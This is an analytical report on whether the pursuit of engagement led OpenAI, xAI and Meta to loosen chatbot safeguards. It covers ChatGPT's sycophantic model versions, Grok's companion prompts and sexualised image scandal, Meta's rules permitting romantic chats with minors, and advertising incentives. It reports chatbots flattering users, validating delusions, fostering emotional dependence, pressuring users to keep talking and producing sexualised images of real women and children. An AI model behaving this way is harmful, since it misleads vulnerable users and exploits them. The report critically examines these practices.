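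The GPT-5 system card describes OpenAI's attempt to restrain the restored model by adjusting its system prompt. In early A/B tests in August, GPT-5's main chat model gave sycophantic replies 69% less often than the latest GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users. GPT-4o was still flattering people unduly about three to four times as often as its replacement. OpenAI did not publish the underlying rates, so those replies may have been common or quite rare.

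The decision to keep GG is in some ways more revealing than the launch of HH, because by then the company's leaders knew about the problem. They accepted some flattery to get a more capable model, rather than to get more users, although a model that is better at coding presumably attracts users too.

The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of these conversations took place during the months when GG was the default, but it's impossible to tell from these cases alone how many of the crises would have happened without the flattery.

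### GPT-5 and the demand for warmth

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and outside experts judged it safer. But some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. After users protested, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. OpenAI (2026) said that these users had wanted more time to move their creative work to a new model, and that they preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

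OpenAI kept tightening its limits for a few weeks. ChatGPT began detecting emotionally sensitive conversations and switching them to GPT-5's slower reasoning model, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*. On 3 October OpenAI updated the default model to recognise distress better. More than 170 mental health experts helped with that work, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025).

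By the middle of October, Altman was ready to loosen the restrictions again. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "candid", "quirky" or "friendly", and Altman also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults. The update meant to help people in distress was then about two weeks old, so OpenAI had had little time to find out how it worked in practice.

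In the same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack who spoke to the Times. PPC Land described orange as one of three urgency levels at OpenAI, along with yellow and red. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that listed among its goals a 5% increase in daily active users by the end of the year. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so the target meant at least ten million more people a day.

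ChatGPT faced real competition from Google's Gemini chatbot, which had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October, according to Wall Street Journal figures that PPC Land cited. A target for daily users also isn't an instruction to weaken a safeguard, since a team could meet it with faster replies or a better search function. The message is important because the head of ChatGPT linked the safer model with weak appeal and included a usage target in the same announcement.

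### A warmer model with worse scores

On 12 November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as "more conversational" than the earlier chat model. OpenAI later wrote that feedback about GPT-4o had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including improvements to their personality. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compared the new model with two versions of GPT-5 Instant. The table shows the addendum's scores, converted into the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies.

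| Test | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 74.9% | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| Emotional reliance | 31.2% | 1.4% | 5.5% |

OpenAI wrote these tests around situations that its existing models handled badly, so the failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. But on the same tests, GPT-5.1 Instant failed about twice as often as the October version on mental health and almost four times as often on emotional reliance (unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT). It was still much safer than the August version.

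Early tests with real users were less worrying. They suggested a slight improvement on mental health and a slight decline on emotional reliance, but OpenAI had low statistical confidence in either result. It released the model and promised to keep investigating.

GPT-5.1 followed Code Orange, but the evidence that Code Orange made the model warmer and less safe is weak. OpenAI had probably begun work on GPT-5.1 before Turley's message, and changes unrelated to warmth can also lower a model's safety score. It is safer to say that OpenAI responded to users who wanted a warmer chatbot, measured some decline in safety, and decided that the decline was acceptable.

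### Code Red and the end of GPT-4o

In a memo to staff on 1 December 2025, Altman raised the alarm to "code red". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that he called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay work on advertising and autonomous agents. His priorities included personalisation, speed and reliability, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman Declares ‘Code Red’* (2025). OpenAI was thus willing to postpone a new source of revenue to make the product more appealing.

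The memo also referred to the kind of user signals OpenAI had used to train GPT-4o. The Journal reported that Altman now thought the company had dealt with the worst effects of relying on user feedback and could benefit from the resulting growth. If that is accurate, he wanted to return to a method that had already gone wrong once, but with better safeguards. However, the passage Low reproduced describes Altman's thinking without quoting him on this.

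OpenAI missed another usage target, separate from its 5% target for daily users. ChatGPT did not reach one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, partly because, it said, only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how much its remaining users liked it, because most people could not have chosen it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had restored the model only for paying subscribers. Some users tried to build replacements, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Developers could still use the model through OpenAI's API. OpenAI also removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT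 on 11 March, only four months after releasing it, according to its *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

Usage may no longer be OpenAI's main measure. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that CNBC obtained that revenue was the most important business metric (송, 2026, *오픈AI 브록먼, “늘어나는 감시” 대비 주문…주간 이용자 12억 명보다 미래 매출 택했다*). ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by then.

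### Did behaviour problems begin to block launches?

After withdrawing HH, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch review. It also promised to let personality faults block a launch even when it had only "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" of them, as it had with HH.

The GPT-5 system card was an encouraging start. In it, OpenAI reported sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, where lower is better. But in the section on sycophancy, OpenAI didn't specify what score would have been bad enough to stop the launch.

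Later system cards are less informative about sycophancy. The GPT-5.1 addendum has no sycophancy result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), which covers the default models of August 2026, has sections on mental health, hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's limits), but none on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, lists many tests of deception and of disobedience to restrictions, but also has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published in October, includes the MentalHealthBench benchmark and tests with simulated users in distress.

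Since GPT-5, these cards have not included a regular sycophancy score, so readers can't use them to check whether ChatGPT is becoming more flattering. OpenAI may well still test for sycophancy without publishing the results. Its tests of emotional reliance partly overlap with sycophancy tests but can't replace them, because a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without making anyone dependent on it.

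The cards also don't show OpenAI stopping a launch because of a model's personality. It released GPT-5.1 Instant despite lower scores on emotional reliance, and GPT-5.6 Sol despite a worse result on self-harm. Neither release clearly broke the promise, because OpenAI had promised only to consider such problems, not to stop a launch over every decline. The promise also covered deception, and OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 suggests that this part has some effect on launches.

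### A measurement failure or a choice of growth?

OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Hannah Wong, its spokesperson, gave the Times the company's usual argument that people come back to ChatGPT because they find it useful. HH is a good counterexample, because people were more likely to return to it daily even though OpenAI soon judged it unfit for release. A longer test might have produced a different result, since flattery can become tiresome, and OpenAI promised in its first explanation to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

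OpenAI had other reasons to be cautious about heavy use. In autumn 2024 its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Heavy use is therefore a poor sign that someone is thriving, though this doesn't establish that it harmed them, because lonely or troubled people may use ChatGPT more.

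The case that the April launch resulted from a measurement failure is fairly strong. HH had passed the existing tests, users preferred it, and OpenAI had no sycophancy score to weigh against those results. The company reversed the launch within days. It later trained GPT-5 to flatter less and initially withdrew GPT-4o from users who loved it. These decisions are hard to explain if OpenAI cared only about growth.

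But OpenAI had also chosen what to measure. It had paid for detailed usage figures since 2023, but in 2025 it still had no launch test for sycophancy. Its competitor Anthropic had already developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI's staff had debated users' emotional dependence on chatbots as early as 2020, when the companion app Replika ran on its technology. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that some of the harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

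The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* took the Times investigation to mean that management had approved HH to put engagement first. This goes further than the reporting. Hill and Valentino-DeVries showed that good performance figures outweighed the testers' unease, but they did not report that anyone had argued for accepting flattery to gain more users.

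On present evidence, the launch of HH looks more like a mistake than a deliberate sacrifice of safety, though OpenAI had made the mistake more likely by measuring use much better than harm. The later decisions are harder to explain as failures of measurement. OpenAI restored GG knowing that it was too flattering, and it had the emotional reliance scores when it released GPT-5.1. It may have judged those risks correctly. To find out whether the hope of more users affected its judgement, an outsider would need the launch records, including the return rates that managers saw and what they wrote about them.

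## What do internal records at xAI and Meta show?

Outsiders have obtained some of the kinds of internal records from xAI and Meta that are missing in OpenAI's case. The Washington Post acquired xAI's instructions for Grok's companion characters, and New Mexico's attorney general obtained, through a lawsuit, emails and messages in which Meta's staff discussed its chatbots. Some former xAI employees and the state of New Mexico suspect company leaders of loosening limits to win users. The evidence for that motive is fairly strong for xAI's companions but weaker for its image scandal and for Meta.

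### Time spent as a goal at xAI

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok, merged with the social network X in March 2025 and with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, early the next year. In early 2026, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin (*Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*) described in the Post how xAI had changed since the previous spring. They interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, as well as people familiar with Musk's thinking, and obtained internal documents. Some sources spoke anonymously because they feared professional retaliation. Musk and xAI did not respond to a detailed request for comment.

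After leaving his US government post in May 2025, Musk was constantly at xAI's offices, where he pressed staff to make Grok more popular. Two people said that in meeting after meeting he championed a new metric, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to the chatbot. A 20-minute chat counts 60 times as much on this metric as a question answered in 20 seconds, so a team working to it has a reason to prefer the longer chat even if the user wanted only the answer.

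Siddiqui and colleagues did not report that xAI trained Grok on the metric or used it to choose between versions. If the metric affected Grok, it most likely did so through managers who knew Musk wanted to raise it.

xAI was also changing its approach to sexual material. A few weeks before Musk left government, it asked its human data team to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual, violent and otherwise disturbing content. This team oversees hundreds of "AI tutors", who label Grok's output to improve it. The Post obtained a copy of the waiver, and two former employees confirmed receiving it. Some staff thought xAI might now be willing to produce whatever would attract and keep users, but that was their inference. On the Post's timeline, the waiver also came before the meetings in which Musk promoted user active seconds, so the metric can't have been the original reason for it.

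Three people said xAI had at first advised several teams to skip sexual material when reviewing data, so that Grok would not learn to produce it. Two people said this advice had changed by the summer of 2025. One, who worked on Grok's image generator, was told it was fine to label AI-generated nudes. Another said the audio team regularly trained Grok on sexually explicit conversations. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's xAI under fire as Grok chatbot flagged for NSFW* reported similar accounts from workers on "Project Rabbit", who transcribed users' conversations and found many explicit, though some of the same people may have spoken to both outlets.

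A company may label sexual images for protective reasons, because a filter also needs examples of what to block. But that doesn't explain why xAI would train Grok on explicit conversations, which its earlier rule was meant to prevent.

### The companions' instructions

Weeks after Musk's return, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious anime-style companion chatbot. The Post obtained and verified source code from Grok's website that contained the companions' system prompts. xAI told Ani to expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", to be extremely jealous and possessive, and to be ready to talk explicitly about sex. Its prompts for other companions included instructions to leave users "breathless and wanting more" and to "toss in a fun question" if the conversation stalled.

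These prompts are better evidence than the interviews because they come from the product itself rather than a former employee's memory. They don't mention user active seconds. Ani's jealousy and temper could be just characterisation, but that is a poor explanation for a rule about reviving a stalled conversation, which has an obvious use in keeping people talking.

Nolan (2026), in *X-odus*, cited a Financial Times report that xAI's companions had drawn less engagement than the company expected, which frustrated Musk. If the report is right, it strengthens the case that engagement was one purpose of the companions, because someone who released them only to defend free expression would have had little reason to mind how much people used them. It is also evidence that a company can write emotional pressure into a chatbot and still not get the usage it wants.

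### The image scandal

In December 2025 xAI built Grok's image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and Grok would post the result publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted over 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine. Many users had asked it to undress real women, and some had asked it to undress children.

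Two groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised: the New York Times, where Conger and colleagues work, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation.

| | CCDH | New York Times |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 |
| People counted | Men, women and children | Women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
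| Total posted | 4.6 million in 11 days | 4.4 million in nine days |
| Estimated sexualised images | 3 million | 1.8 million |

The CCDH scaled up from its sample. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, it classed 12,995 of the 20,000 images as sexualised:

12,995 ÷ 20,000 × 4.6 million ≈ 3 million

The sample included 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which scales up to about 23,000 by the same calculation. The sample is large enough that chance could move the estimate of 3 million by only about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children rests on far fewer images, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

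The way the CCDH classified images casts more doubt on its estimate than sampling error does. According to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, the CCDH used an AI tool to sort the sample, counted people in swimwear, and did not look at users' prompts. Its total therefore includes both altered photographs of real people and images of people who do not exist, so 3 million is not a count of victims. The CCDH is also a longtime opponent of Musk, who sued it in 2023 over its research on X, lost, and has appealed. But the Times used a different method and a narrower definition, checked some of the results by hand, and still found well over a million images.

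### Warnings and restrictions

Two people told the Post that X's safety teams had repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities. X usually caught child abuse material by matching it against a database of known images, but a newly edited picture has no match there. Safety staff at X also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact.

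For most of 2025, xAI's safety team had only two or three people, according to two of the Post's sources, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens in similar roles. Herald Business, summarising a report in the technology publication The Information, said the team had about six people late in the year and had since shrunk. Both figures could be right if xAI hired a few people towards the end of 2025. In early December, three senior employees responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced they were leaving.

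On 8 January X limited image generation by Grok's account to users who paid for certain features. This cut the number of images sharply, but critics accused the company of charging for abuse. About a week later X stopped the account from producing pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. They also found that Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described an investigation that found such material still on Grok.

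Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He also said that Grok would refuse to make anything illegal, and that xAI immediately fixed any fault that users exploited with adversarial prompts. Because he referred only to naked images, his statement leaves out most of what the CCDH counted, which included images of people in underwear and swimwear.

### Usage, ideology or neglect?

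Musk had reasons other than usage to want a less restricted chatbot. Well before anyone reported a push for user active seconds, he launched Grok as a "maximally truth-seeking" alternative to what he called "woke" competitors and gave it an edgy, sometimes vulgar manner. The writer Ashley St. Clair told the Post that he often showed her messages asking engineers to make Grok more "based", slang for defiantly unconcerned with others' approval. She is not a neutral witness, because she was in a custody dispute with Musk and was a target of Grok's images, but her account fits what he says in public. *xAI's Grok Chatbot Generates Harmful Content Amid Lax Safety Controls* (2026), a summary in the OECD's database of AI incidents, reports that former employees also said he had encouraged weaker safety measures.

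Ideology could explain why xAI permitted sexual content, but not why it told its companions to keep conversations going. A desire to increase usage explains that instruction better, though a belief in fewer restrictions may have made the choice easier.

Neglect explains much of what happened with the images. xAI had a tiny safety team, X's filters were unsuited to new images, and staff did not know whom to call. If the sources are right that managers had received repeated warnings, this neglect was not innocent. But nobody has published a record of a manager keeping the editing tool open because it brought in users. Musk publicised Grok's rising usage during the scandal. Without mentioning the images, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced on 6 January that four days of heavy traffic had produced the highest engagement in X's history. Their posts are evidence that the company welcomed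 the traffic, but they don't show that it had planned for it.

### Did Grok keep the users?

Grok's average daily downloads were 72% higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same period in December, according to figures the Post obtained from Sensor Tower, a market research firm. Grok also rose into the top ten on Apple's list of free apps, from dozens of places below ChatGPT. But xAI had also released a new model, Musk was promoting Grok heavily, and the scandal gave it enormous publicity. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how many of the new users came for sexual images. Downloads are also a poor measure of growth because they include people who open the app once and never return.

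SpaceX told investors that about 117 million people a month were using Grok's features at the end of March, up from about 89 million at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Filing Put Grok AI Features at 117 Million Users in March* (2026). That is a 31% rise in a quarter, but it is unclear from the two totals how much of it came before X restricted the images in January. Some of the rise may reflect growth in X, which gained about 30 million users over the same three months, as Social Media Today reported from the filing.

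The separate Grok app lost users, according to Similarweb estimates in Aaj TV's *Elon Musk's Grok loses users in 2026 as rivals surge ahead* (2026). It fell from 13.9 million daily users in March to 12.2 million in April, and from the second most used chatbot app in the world in January to fifth in April. These figures are compatible with SpaceX's, which count everyone who uses Grok's features at least once in a month, including on X. Together, the two sets of figures suggest that Grok reached more people for at least a few months but was losing regular app users by the spring.

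Two recent xAI employees estimated that pornographic images and videos, adult role play and similar activity made up "well over half" of Grok's overall traffic, The Information reported in June 2026 (passage reproduced in Gruber, 2026). It also reported that much of the consumer demand came from Grok's looser rules. According to Herald Business, even xAI's coding model received a significant share of pornographic requests, apparently because it was cheaper to use.

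Neither employee's method is public, and the share of traffic that is sexual can differ from the share of users who make sexual requests. If 10 people in every 100 each make 15 sexual requests a day and the other 90 each make one ordinary request, the 10 account for 150 of the 240 requests, or 63% of the traffic. SpaceX could settle the question, but according to Herald Business it disclosed only that xAI's models were making 10 billion images and 2 billion videos a month in early 2026, not how many were sexual.

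If the estimates are roughly right, tightening its limits would now be expensive for xAI. Some customers already object to them. Novak's *I Want Everything Completely Uncensored* (2026) published complaints about Grok that he obtained from the US Federal Trade Commission, including the one quoted in its title. But loose limits are expensive too. The OECD's *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026) reported that SpaceX had set aside more than $500 million for possible litigation losses, partly over Grok's images. According to The Jerusalem Post, SpaceX also warned investors that it could lose access to some markets because of investigations into the images. It is therefore unclear whether sexual content has made xAI money overall, even if it has brought in users.

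### Meta's written standards

The first important record from Meta was "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a rulebook of more than 200 pages that Reuters revealed in August 2025. It defined which replies staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's chatbots. Global News carried the Reuters account in *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The standards allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to praise a child's attractiveness, but prohibited describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

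Meta confirmed that the document was authentic, and removed the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said that Meta prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. He conceded that Meta had enforced its rules inconsistently. A Meta representative told Engadget that the passages were hypotheticals, not actual policy.

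These replies are hard to reconcile with a document that defined acceptable behaviour for the people training the chatbots. Reviewers may have missed a bad example, since they could have approved the 200 pages without reading every line. But the writers drew fine distinctions elsewhere. They told staff that a chatbot should refuse some sexual requests for pictures of Taylor Swift outright, but could deflect another by showing her holding an enormous fish. Simple inattention is therefore unlikely to explain the document as a whole.

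Meta's standards are weak evidence of a commercial motive. The published extracts do not mention usage, and the standards were also permissive on subjects with no obvious link to it. They allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or a false story about a member of the British royal family if it added a disclaimer. Meta probably did not expect such content to bring many people back every day. A general reluctance to refuse requests would explain these rules better than a plan to increase romantic chats.

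### The New Mexico emails

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Meta released its companion chatbots a few weeks or months later. The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, obtained messages about the chatbots through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The messages became public on 26 January 2026, and Reuters described them in a report that DZRH News published as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026).

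In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to create romantic characters under 18 for adults. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of global safety, agreed that staff should push to block them. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, feared that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the companions. He asked in an email whether that was "really what we want these products to be known for" and said a backlash was inevitable.

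In the messages, an employee reported in February 2024 that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wanted to block explicit conversations for "at least younger teens" and opposed letting adults use underage characters for romance. The safety staff also opposed the romantic use of underage characters. But according to a summary of a meeting on 20 February, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to let adults have "racier conversation on topics like sex". He also believed that Meta should frame its narrative around "general principles of choice and non-censorship".

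In March 2024, one Meta employee told another that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls to turn GenAI off", but the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark decision". The two also discussed staff working on "Romance AI chatbots" that Meta would allow for users under 18.

Stone accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". He pointed out that even the selected messages showed Zuckerberg asking for explicit chatbots to be kept from younger users. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* also reports Meta's statement that parents had long been able to see whether their teenagers were chatting with AI characters on Instagram, and that it had announced further controls in October 2025. But parents who can see this can't necessarily turn the chatbot off, and Meta did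 not address Zuckerberg's 2024 decision in the quoted statement.

Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages cited in the January filing. The evidence on parental controls is particularly indirect, because an employee was repeating what the AI group's leaders had said about Zuckerberg's decision. Those leaders may have reported it accurately or used his name to end an argument. The meeting summary is more direct, but someone else wrote it. The emails from Sinha, Davis and Clegg are much firmer evidence on a different point, that senior staff warned Meta about these risks around the time it released the companions.

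### How the case ended

In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled people about how safe Facebook and Instagram were for young users. It counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million in total. After a second trial, held without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms the community at large. He ordered it to pay another $567 million for young people's mental health, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*. Meta said it would appeal.

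Biedscheid's order lasts five years and covers chatbots. Meta must prevent children in New Mexico from having romantic or sexualised interactions with them, and must prevent adults there from using chatbots to simulate or discuss a sexualised interaction with a child. In a separate case, covered by PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026), Meta must pay the state $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy.

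ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports that the judge found Meta had intentionally used features to keep people, especially teenagers, on its platforms longer. But the features listed were endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and content recommendations. The finding makes it more plausible that Meta would treat chatbots the same way, but does not establish that it did.

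### Was Meta after usage?

New Mexico's lawyers alleged that Meta put product expansion and user engagement ahead of safety, according to IBTimes UK's *Zuckerberg Overruled His Own Safety Experts to Keep 'Romantic' AI Chatbots Online*. None of the messages Reuters quoted links a decision about chatbots to a usage target. The only reason they attribute to Zuckerberg, choice and non-censorship, appears to be a principle. But the summary recorded it as a way to frame the "narrative", so it may have been either his actual reason or how he wanted Meta to present a decision made on other grounds.

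The A/B tests that Nie and colleagues described show that Meta cared about engagement with its characters. But those tests began several months after the February meeting, and Nie and colleagues did not single out romantic chats. Meta might also have rejected parental controls to avoid delaying the launch while it built them, which would be a commercial reason but not a wish for longer or more intimate conversations.

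Neglect is the least convincing explanation for what happened at Meta, because safety staff raised the risks, senior people discussed them, and someone rejected at least some of the proposed limits. It remains unclear whether the motive was ideology or a desire to increase usage, and both may have led Zuckerberg to the same decision.

Neither Meta nor the state has published figures showing whether looser romantic limits attracted or retained users. Any gain among teenagers was temporary, because Meta suspended their access to its AI characters in January 2026, shortly before the emails became public.

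## How do subscriptions, advertising and business customers change the incentive?

Depending on who pays, a company may want more users without wanting each of them to use its chatbot more. A subscriber pays the same fee however many messages they send, while advertisers pay when people see or click on their advertisements. A business customer pays for a service that it can safely offer to its own customers, and people who pay for a companion chatbot are partly paying for a relationship.

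### What a heavy user is worth

Every reply costs the company some computing, so the two main ways of charging consumers work out like this:

monthly profit from a subscriber = fee − (cost per reply × replies)

monthly profit from advertising = (advertisements per reply × income per advertisement − cost per reply) × replies

Suppose a heavy user gets 3,000 replies a month, or about 100 a day. The subscription costs $20. The free version shows an advertisement with 13% of replies and earns 4 cents per advertisement. The 13% comes from *ChatGPT Shows an Ad in 1 in 8 Responses* (Robinson, 2026), for which Evertune, a company that sells marketing software, examined more than 400,000 ChatGPT replies. The other figures are illustrative.

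| Cost per reply | Replies a month | Computing cost | Profit, subscription | Profit, advertising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 cents | 3,000 | $6 | $14 | $9.60 |
| 0.2 cents | 6,000 | $12 | $8 | $19.20 |
| 1 cent | 3,000 | $30 | −$10 | −$14.40 |
| 1 cent | 6,000 | $60 | −$40 | −$28.80 |

Extra use always costs the company money under the subscription. Under advertising, the average reply earns 0.52 cents (13% of 4 cents), so extra use is profitable only if a reply costs less than that. A company whose model is expensive to run and whose advertisements earn little has no immediate reason to prolong conversations, but it gains one as computing gets cheaper.

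The table understates how much subscriptions reward heavy use, because it leaves out renewal. If 90% of subscribers renew each month, the average subscriber pays for ten months. If 95% renew, the average is 20 months. At 0.2 cents a reply, someone who gets 3,000 replies a month and stays for ten months is worth $140 after the cost of replies, while someone who gets 6,000 and stays for 20 months is worth $160. A company can therefore profit from heavier use, despite the higher monthly cost, if heavier users stay longer. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update, and set its Code Orange target for daily users, before ChatGPT carried any advertisements.

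### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI announced plans to advertise in ChatGPT in January 2026, in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), and began a US test on 9 February. Advertisements are shown to logged-in adults on the free plan and on Go, which costs $8 a month in the US. The more expensive Plus and Pro plans and the business and education plans have none. Free users can turn advertisements off, but they then get fewer messages a day, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI thus openly treats advertisements as a way to pay for computing.

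OpenAI published five principles for its advertising programme, two of which directly concern how the chatbot behaves. Under "answer independence", advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and appear separately with a label. Under "long-term value", OpenAI wrote, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also promised to put users' trust and experience ahead of revenue, keep conversations private from advertisers, and let users switch off personalisation.

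During the test, OpenAI chose advertisements based on the topic of the chat and the user's past chats and reactions to advertisements. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), a language model interprets the chat and picks candidate advertisements, in a system separate from the one that writes the reply. What users tell ChatGPT therefore affects which advertisements they see, though OpenAI promises that advertisements don't affect the answers. This gives the company a reason to want users to confide in ChatGPT, even if advertisers never see the chats.

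ChatGPT's advertising programme has grown fast. By the end of August it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on 21 October, reported 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers to date.

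A billion dollars is still small for OpenAI, about a twentieth of the $20 billion it took in during 2025, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. OpenAI had just over a billion weekly users in August, so this comes to roughly $1 per user a year. Many of those users saw no advertisements, because they were paying, under 18 or living in a country the programme had not reached. Even if only one in ten saw any, that would be about $10 a year each, against $187 for the heavy user in the example. OpenAI doesn't publish its cost per reply, so nobody outside the company can say whether longer conversations on the free plan make or lose money.

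The incentive also depends on how advertisers pay. They can pay per thousand views or per click, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). By August most campaigns used bids based on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases. To an advertiser who pays this way, five minutes spent choosing a mattress may be worth far more than an hour of aimless chat. ChatGPT's advertising may therefore reward conversations about buying things more than long ones, which would make it somewhat less like social media than critics suppose.

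### Have the rules held?

The best outside evidence on this is an audit by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa, which Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them* described in August. They ran 91 simulated accounts through more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 advertisements, or about one for every 35 conversations. This is far fewer than Robinson's one in eight replies, so the rate evidently depends a great deal on what people ask and when. The advertisements were clearly separated from the answers, as OpenAI had promised.

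Accounts associated with poorer neighbourhoods were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds fell by 2% for every extra $1,000 of median household income, so they would be about 64% lower for an account whose neighbourhood median was $50,000 higher. The researchers could not tell whether OpenAI's system, advertisers' choices or the simulated conversations caused the difference.

An audit of this kind can check labels and layout, but it can't establish that advertising had no effect on how OpenAI trained the model. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* objected that, without access to training data or fine-tuning, users cannot find out whether OpenAI has subtly tweaked answers to favour a product. This is a reason to want better access, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI has tweaked answers.

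At the launch, OpenAI barred advertisements near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August the company was accepting some health and finance advertisements and had changed its advertising rules four times since March. The change need not break the original rule, since a health product can be advertised without placing the advertisement beside someone's account of their symptoms. OpenAI had also said from the beginning that it would expand as its safeguards matured.

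### Zoë Hitzig's resignation

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned over the advertising and explained why in a New York Times essay, which DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made*. She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but worried about later versions, because the company was building a business that "creates strong incentives to override its own rules". She pointed to Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes. Facebook later dropped the votes, and the US Federal Trade Commission found that privacy changes presented as giving users more control had made private information public.

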